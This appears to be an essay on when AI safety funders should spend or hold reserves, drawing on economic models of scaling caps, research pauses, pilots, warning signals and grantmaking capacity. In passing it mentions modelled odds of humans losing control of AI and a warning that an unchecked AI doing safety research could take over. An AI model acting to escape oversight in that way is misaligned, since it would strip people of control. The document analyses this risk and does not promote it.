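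Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, their cap is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. Other rules give the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to change them. For example, a regulator could set the same cap and also promise the developer a bonus for getting close to it. Once scaling was under way, the regulator would want to cancel the bonus, because without it the developer would stop sooner if it learned something bad.

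A rule can also fail because the developer stops or continues just to get better terms. Or time may rule out some of the possibilities that justified the rule, leaving the regulator guarding against dangers it knows are gone. The cap avoids the first problem because stopping early reveals bad news, which is no reason to loosen the cap. A regulator that decided afresh every year would keep choosing the cap, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance.

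The theorem doesn't determine how high the cap should be, which depends on what the regulator believes. It also relies on comparing rules by their worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that this is often a good way to choose policies, but they defend it for risky technologies, where the worst case is both plausible and very bad. Even so, they think in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because people have learned a great deal from further scaling without significant harm.

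### Deploy, pilot or wait

A firm that wants to build AI into its work is instead uncertain how good AI will soon become. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, gives the firm three choices. It can deploy AI now, at a large cost it can't recover; run a cheap pilot, which earns nothing yet but builds skills such as checking the AI's output; or do nothing for now. Later the firm sees how much AI has improved and, if it hasn't yet deployed, can either deploy or drop the idea.

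AI improves regardless of what the firm does, so the firm can learn about that progress by waiting. In the model, the pilot gives the firm skill that it can't get by waiting, but no new information.

Faster expected progress makes deploying, piloting and waiting all more attractive, so the question is which gains most. A system deployed today captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements, because the firm built it around today's AI. Let k be the firm's present skill, d the skill it would gain by deploying, and ℓ the skill it would gain from a pilot. A small rise in expected progress helps waiting more than deploying if

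k × (chance that deploying later will pay) > ρ(k + d).

It helps the pilot more than deploying if

(k + ℓ) × (chance that deploying later will pay, given the pilot) > ρ(k + d).

In Tewari's example, k is 0.8, d is 0.2 and ℓ is 0.4. If a deployed system captures 20 percent of later progress, the second condition holds whenever later deployment has more than a 17 percent chance of being worthwhile. If it captures 80 percent, that chance must exceed 67 percent.

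The next table gives the value of each choice for two expected levels of future AI, where today's level is 1. The 50 percent column comes from putting that figure into Tewari's formula.

| Expected future level | Deploy, capturing 20% | Deploy, capturing 50% | Pilot | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.130 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.415 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

A firm whose system would capture half of later progress should deploy now if it expects progress of 1.8 and run a pilot if it expects 2.4. In this example, faster expected progress is a reason to delay full commitment, but not to do nothing. The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari discloses working for a firm that invests in AI.

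The pilot beats waiting only if the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. An impressive demonstration doesn't meet this condition if it teaches the firm nothing it can use with the next model. A safety team that builds monitoring tools around one company's current models is likewise deploying with a low ρ. A small project that works out how to test any monitoring tool is closer to a good pilot.

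### When to stop for safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI lab that can pause development to do safety research. It covers the period from when the lab has an Automated Coder until its AI dominates top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Safety knowledge lowers the danger from every later AI model. At full speed, half of what the lab learns about safety requires computing power set aside for safety research. The rest comes from work that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying models already in use.

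Let m be the knowledge that a month of research adds, A the total danger still ahead, and w the monthly danger from keeping the current model running. If development then resumes as before, a month's pause reduces total danger by about

mA − w.

At the start, A is 1.386, the total that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With the usual share of computing power devoted to safety, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so the first month of a pause saves 0.117. Later pauses save less, because the current model is more dangerous and less of the danger is still ahead. From about month 16, such a pause does more harm than good.

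Pausing later might still be better because stronger models may make safety research more productive, and because knowledge gained from early models may not apply to later ones. Gan tested both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which computing power shifts from developing stronger models to safety research.

| Research productivity at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Chance of catastrophe, pausing at once | Chance of catastrophe, pausing in the best month |
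| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | All | 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, the lab loses only 3 percentage points by pausing too soon, while pausing immediately gains 45 points over never pausing.

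A limit on monthly danger can push the best date for a pause even later. In the last row's case, a limit of 0.15 a month means the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause would leave too little knowledge to protect the final models, and a lab that paused later would already have exceeded the limit.

### What a regulator can promise

Gan's regulator must set rules without knowing how productive safety research is. Suppose it wants to guarantee that monthly danger stays below about 0.049 and that no milestone comes more than 12 months late. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. If research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, a lab that did nothing but safety research would need 17.2 months to bring the danger within the limit. Development can take at most 30 months in all, so if productivity might be less than 57 percent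 (17.2/30) of that estimate, no rule can guarantee both.

If the regulator can rule out productivity below 69 percent, a workable rule is for the lab to do only safety research for a year and then follow its original development path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the original path needs one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. At 69 percent productivity, this leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Evidence that rules out low productivity therefore lets the regulator make a promise it otherwise could not.

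In the companion paper, Gan compared constant divisions of computing power under 13 assumptions about how safety research might work, and the results give an estimate of the harm from committing too early. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also make AI more capable, the best single rule leaves the chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than a rule chosen with full knowledge of how safety research works. The lab can afford the same rules in all ten cases, and the ranking of those rules is nearly the same.

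Where safety work makes AI more capable, committing early can lose 5.9 points in the main case. This side effect reduces delays and costs, so a regulator that knew about it could allow for more safety research. Knowing about it in advance would prevent the whole loss, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

These comparisons leave out rules that change as the regulator learns, so they don't show how much such rules could help. A rule can also be close to the best available and still be terrible. In the main case, the chosen rule leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe if the danger continues after the final milestone.

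### What carries over to the arrival date

Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo model uncertainty about whether a technology is harmful. Tewari models uncertainty about how good AI will become, and Gan models uncertainty about how well safety research works. None of these models is about learning when AI will arrive.

News about the arrival date is most like Tewari's, because funders mostly receive it without effort. Someone has to produce it, but one evaluator's findings can inform every funder. This is a reason to keep some money flexible, but not to postpone finding out which safety methods work.

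Suppose only one of two methods will work, each is equally likely to be the right one, and a pilot would show which. Without the pilot, a funder would split the reserve between them and waste half of it, as with the crash and slow programmes. The pilot is therefore worth up to half the reserve. Free news about the arrival date doesn't change that figure, provided the pilot finishes in time.

The argument for adopting AI gradually does not apply to safety spending, because slowing scaling preserves the chance to stop, while slowing safety work leaves less preparation done by every possible arrival date. A cap on scaling could also help by delaying AI's arrival, which Cook and Corlouer assumed a funder could not do. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when waiting also gives people time to fix the harms, as long as the harms don't become easier to fix at larger scales.

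"Pilot early, commit late" works for a safety funder only if there will be time to commit. Tewari's firm can always deploy later, but the funder may not be able to. In the example with 50 percent capture and an expected level of 2.4, suppose AI might arrive before the second decision. A finished programme would keep its value, but the funder could no longer start one. If the probability of AI arriving that early exceeds 37 percent, committing now is better than running the pilot.

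Gan's case for learning first also applies well when AI timelines are uncertain, because lasting knowledge is useful whenever AI arrives. How long knowledge lasts is uncertain, though. Cook and Corlouer assumed that research loses about 3 percent of its value a year. In the last two rows of Gan's table, half of the early knowledge is lost after 18 months of full-speed development.

In Gan's simulations, committing early lost little when the unknowns did not change which choices were affordable. That finding probably does not apply to AI timelines, because news about the arrival date changes how many years a budget has to cover. In the three-stage example, a funder who committed to a fixed schedule achieved 4 percent less than one who recomputed the schedule when the date became known.

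## Whether reserves can still be used after a warning

Changing a schedule when news arrives helps only if the remaining money can still be put to use. For a reserve held until AI is close, a warning has to come early enough for the funder to believe it and turn the money into useful work.

Suppose the funder sees a 60 percent chance that a warning comes in time and, if it does, a 70 percent chance that they believe it and act. If they act, they expect to turn half of the reserve into useful work. On average, then, 21 percent of the reserve becomes useful work. Ignoring investment returns, each dollar that gets used must achieve 4.8 times as much as a dollar spent today for the reserve to match spending now. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* thought that a donor who waits a couple of years will probably know whether AI is close, but won't have time left for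 the projects that would then look best.

### Cook and Corlouer's fire alarm

Cook and Corlouer added an optional fire alarm to their model. When it goes off, the funder learns exactly how long is left until AGI arrives, then spends a set fraction of the remaining money at a constant rate over that time. They guessed that the warning time would be half a year, by imagining a leading company that has built AGI but is holding it back for safety, and asking how long a less careful rival would take to catch up.

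Compared with having no alarm, spending 10 percent of the money over six months raised the discounted chance of success by 36 percent, and spending 20 percent over a year raised it by 56 percent.

Cook and Corlouer assumed these fractions rather than optimizing them. Leftover money is worthless in their model, so the funder would want to spend all of it. The 10 percent is a guess at how much the funder would manage to spend, since some assets are hard to sell, transactions take time, and the funder may doubt that the alarm is real. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from 1 to 50 percent.

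The 36 percent is also not the value of holding a large reserve. Let R be the stock of research when the alarm sounds, m the money then spent on research, and T the length of the warning in years. With their default inputs, the stock at arrival, R̂, follows

R̂^0.7 = R^0.7 + 0.7 × m^0.05 × T^0.95.

Doubling the money raises the last term by 3.5 percent, while doubling the warning time raises it by 93 percent. A funder with a tenth as much money would still get 89 percent of the term's value, or 79 percent for influence, where the exponent on money is 0.1. Most of the gain therefore comes from having some time and some money, and much more money adds very little.

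They chose such low exponents because they expected panic, secrecy and companies wary of outsiders. They also listed reasons why money spent late might achieve more than usual. For example, people would know better what AGI looks like and be more willing to help.

Trammell objected to this part of the model because the exponents differ before and after the alarm, which makes the comparison between early and late spending depend on the unit of money. Spending $400 million a year on research is about 4.5 times as productive before the alarm as after it if the modeller counts in millions, but 141 times if they count in single dollars and leave the other constants unchanged. The 36 and 56 percent figures are therefore rough illustrations at best.

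The alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it sounds. Cook and Corlouer called this "perhaps" unexpected and did not explain it. A likely reason is the S-shaped success curve, whose slope is proportional to Q(1 − Q), where Q is the chance of success. If last-minute work lifts Q from 10 to 13.6 percent, the slope becomes 31 percent steeper, so each unit of earlier preparation adds more to the chance of success. Above 50 percent the effect reverses. Their inputs also make last-minute work more productive when it can build on more earlier work, which favours early spending too. This explanation is inferred from the equations, and nobody seems to have tested it by changing one input at a time.

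In Cook's later search over many possible worlds, by contrast, the alarm probably lowered early spending. That version assumed that money is as productive after the alarm as before it, which gives the funder a much stronger reason to save and probably explains the opposite result. Whether a funder should hold money for an alarm therefore depends mostly on how much that money can still achieve afterwards.

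### Will anyone recognise the alarm?

Cook and Corlouer's alarm is never wrong and leaves no doubt about the date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that nothing like it will happen. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 percent of the time. He thinks people fear looking foolish more than they doubt the danger. A real fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

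Yudkowsky argued that signs of AGI will always be open to dispute. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Impressive AI results are also ambiguous, because the hard-looking tasks that AI masters first tend to be easier than people had thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed.

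Yudkowsky also thought that putting off donations becomes a habit. In the institute's early years, people who had planned to give "next year" often postponed again when that year came. If everyone ever agreed that AGI was close, safety work would no longer be neglected, so a donor who had waited for that agreement would add little.

In a reply, the researcher Katja Grace (2021) disputed the account of fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thought societies usually respond to danger without any such alarm, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. She thought embarrassment makes the response too slow but doesn't prevent it.

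Events so far support Yudkowsky's claim that people won't agree on a sign that AGI is near. The online explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a typical candidate. AI systems reached that standard in the summer of 2025, but that summer Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts to later dates. METR's findings in November 2026 came closer to an alarm, since many people revised their timelines at once, but sceptics such as Erdil still expected a much longer wait.

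There is also some evidence that raising an alarm is embarrassing. One writer soon retracted a 2022 post, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, and apologised for it, while standing by its probabilities for roughly human-level AI. The writer did this partly out of embarrassment, but had also come to doubt that an alarm would produce the careful, coordinated effort that was needed.

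But Grace's account fits the behaviour of the largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, admitted half expecting AI progress to slow in each of the past few years. After being wrong repeatedly, Berger came to see fast progress as the default. No single event had persuaded the organisation, but it had set up work on responding to short timelines and was looking for ways to act with more urgency.

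A funder can act before everyone agrees, but it may still need other people to share its view, because researchers won't leave good jobs and officials won't pass emergency rules based on one foundation's forecast alone.

### From money to work

Unlike money, labour can't be saved for later. A researcher who does nothing useful in 2026 can't do two years' work in 2027. After a warning, the funder has to find people, check their plans and wait while they learn the subject. Some research also has to be done in sequence, however many people join.

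Recent growth shows how quickly funders can increase their grants. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical safety research, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after publishing a detailed request for proposals and simplifying its approvals. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, lists eleven funders that together gave a little over half a billion dollars in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of its figures are best guesses. For example, it expects $350 million from Longview Philanthropy because it doubled Longview's estimated total for the first half of the year. The figures also count grants rather than finished work, which may take years.

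Suppose a funder is spending $1 billion a year when a warning comes, and can then expand 3.4 times a year, the rate at which Coefficient Giving's technical grants grew in 2025. The last column shows how much more it could spend before arrival than if it had carried on as before.

| Length of warning | Spending without expansion | Spending with expansion | Extra money used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
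| 3 months | $0.25 billion | $0.29 billion | $0.04 billion |
| 6 months | $0.50 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.19 billion |
| 1 year | $1.00 billion | $1.97 billion | $0.97 billion |
| 2 years | $2.00 billion | $8.67 billion | $6.67 billion |

With six months' warning, the funder could use only about $190 million of its reserve. With two years' warning, it could use a reserve several times its current annual budget. The calculation may overstate how much the funder could spend, because growing from $46 million is probably easier than growing from $1 billion. But funders may also relax their standards in an emergency, which would let them spend more than calculated.

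People disagree about how much of a reserve could still be used after a warning. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, projected about $1 billion in AI grants that year from the organisation's main donor. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and with one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The organisation had extended its application deadline because too few people applied.

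In an objection to the post, the writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he said could each use another $10 million. He added that a smaller fund hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then grant millions of dollars. The post's author replied that an organisation may have a funding gap because it wants a wider range of donors, because the extra work would not meet Coefficient Giving's standard, or because staff there haven't had time to look. According to the reply, staff also spend much of their time working out which organisations are missing and recruiting founders for them.

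Both could be right about what happens after a warning. Existing organisations could absorb some money within weeks, but Alexander's five would account for only $50 million. New ones take far longer. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme whose first group had five fellows. It took years to reach its current size of around 100 people per group, with several groups a year.

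Other things become harder to buy late. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay in favour of giving early, points out that organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies. Influence also becomes more expensive, as in Cook and Corlouer's model. By October 2026, safety advocates were spending heavily on American elections, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Money that becomes available after an election can't affect the result.

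The main reason for optimism about money spent late is that it might buy work from AI instead of people, as MacAskill and Davidson said on Forethought's podcast. The researcher Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that leading AI companies plan to rely increasingly on AI for safety. If this works, the limits in the table would no longer apply.

Cotra also warned that, under this plan, checking everything the AI produces would slow the work down, but not checking it may give an untrustworthy system the power to take over. So money spent late will buy more if somebody has already worked out how to trust AI research. The advice in a written summary of the interview is to concentrate before then on things that inherently take a long time. A funder might also be unable to buy enough computing power, or a company might keep its best model for itself.

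In early 2026, funders were not ready to spend reserves on AI labour for safety. Berger wrote that there was a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour this way and an actual funding plan. Without such a plan, a donor who is saving to buy AI labour is also counting on someone to write one in time.

### What the reserve earns

High returns could make up for low odds of using the money. Suppose the funder who expects 21 percent of the reserve to do any good holds $100 for three years. The last column shows how much a dollar used then must achieve, compared with a dollar spent today, for holding the money to break even.

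| Yearly return | Reserve after three years | Average amount that does any good | Required usefulness of a late dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $116 | $24 | 4.1 times |
| 40% | $274 | $58 | 1.7 times |
| 100% | $800 | $168 | 0.6 times |

The 5 percent is Dickens's usual assumption. The 100 percent is the top of the range that a reader of *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* suggested for funds that invest in AI. The 40 percent is the annual return if that reader's thirtyfold gain takes a decade. The reader thought well-chosen investments could do better.

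Dickens replied that past returns of 50 to 100 percent are, if anything, weak evidence of poor future returns. Shares that have done unusually well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards, and successful funds tend to fall back to average.

Forethought expects much higher returns because it thinks markets have not taken an intelligence explosion seriously. A donor who relies on this mispricing is betting on AI as well as planning for it. The table also assumes that the funder can use half of the reserve however large it becomes. If hiring limits spending, the funder can spend only about $190 million extra during a six-month warning, even if the reserve has grown eightfold. Very high returns are therefore useful mainly to a funder who expects a long warning or expects to buy AI labour.

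The money may also be hard to reach. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of safety funding depended on two AI companies listing their shares. Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, though not all of it will go to AI safety. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A warning may also move share prices sharply. A sign that AI is close might raise them, but a frightening accident followed by strict regulation might lower them just when donors want to sell.

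Finally, money may stop being useful when AI arrives. A critic in the discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money* thought that by then people will either have already lost or be succeeding with plenty of funding, so the best chances to help will have passed. Even if MacAskill and Davidson are right that AGI is not a deadline for spending, a safety funder may still face a deadline before AGI, because preparations may have to be in place by then.

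### What a usable trigger needs

People who propose to wait should be able to say what sign they are waiting for, how much time it would leave, and which projects they would start then. Yudkowsky set that standard in 2017 and doubted that any project would meet it, because anything worth doing after the sign would probably be worth starting now.

A reserve makes most sense for work that can't be done yet. This might include buying safety research from future AI systems, studying the final models after companies train them, and showing lawmakers evidence from a future incident. A reserve makes little sense for training researchers or building trust with officials, which a funder could start now and would need to finish before the warning.

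The funder can do much of the preparation before a warning. *What's wrong with grantmaking* separates three jobs that applicants usually do together: diagnosing what a field needs, designing a project, and carrying it out. A foundation could finish the first two in advance and agree terms with an existing team, so that only the payment and the work itself remain. Yudkowsky advised students who planned to donate later to give about $5 every three months, changing the amount and the organisation each time, so that they kept practising the decision. A foundation could practise in a similar way by releasing a small part of its reserve each quarter.

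The signal must be measurable, and the funder must decide beforehand which measurement counts. Suppose a foundation had promised to release its reserve once AI sped up progress at a leading company by a factor of 1.5. METR's findings in November 2026 implied a factor of 1.7, but its other estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. Unless the trustees had already agreed to use the central estimate, they could have spent weeks arguing about whether the condition had been met.

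The funder then has to compare the remaining warning time with how long everything will take. The figures below are illustrative and are in months from when the evidence is published.

| Step | Unprepared funder | Prepared funder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide to act | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sell assets and transfer the money | 3 | 0.5 |
| Find people and start | 6 | 1 |
| Produce something useful | 6 | 4 |
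| Total | 17 | 6 |

If preparation had to be in place by the time a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived, the funders would have about 3, 8 to 10, or 19 months, depending on which method from Lifland and colleagues' November calculations is used. Neither funder could finish in 3 months. Only the prepared funder could finish in 8 to 10 months, and both could finish in 19.

More reliable warnings usually come later, so waiting for certainty can leave too little time to use the reserve well. The prepared funder gains nothing from a perfectly reliable warning three months before arrival, but could use one that comes a year ahead and is right only half the time. After the early warning, they could spend part of the reserve on work that would be useful even if the warning proved false, and keep the rest until the evidence is stronger. An Anthropic employee who couldn't sell until spring 2027 could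 not have done this in November, however good their plan was.
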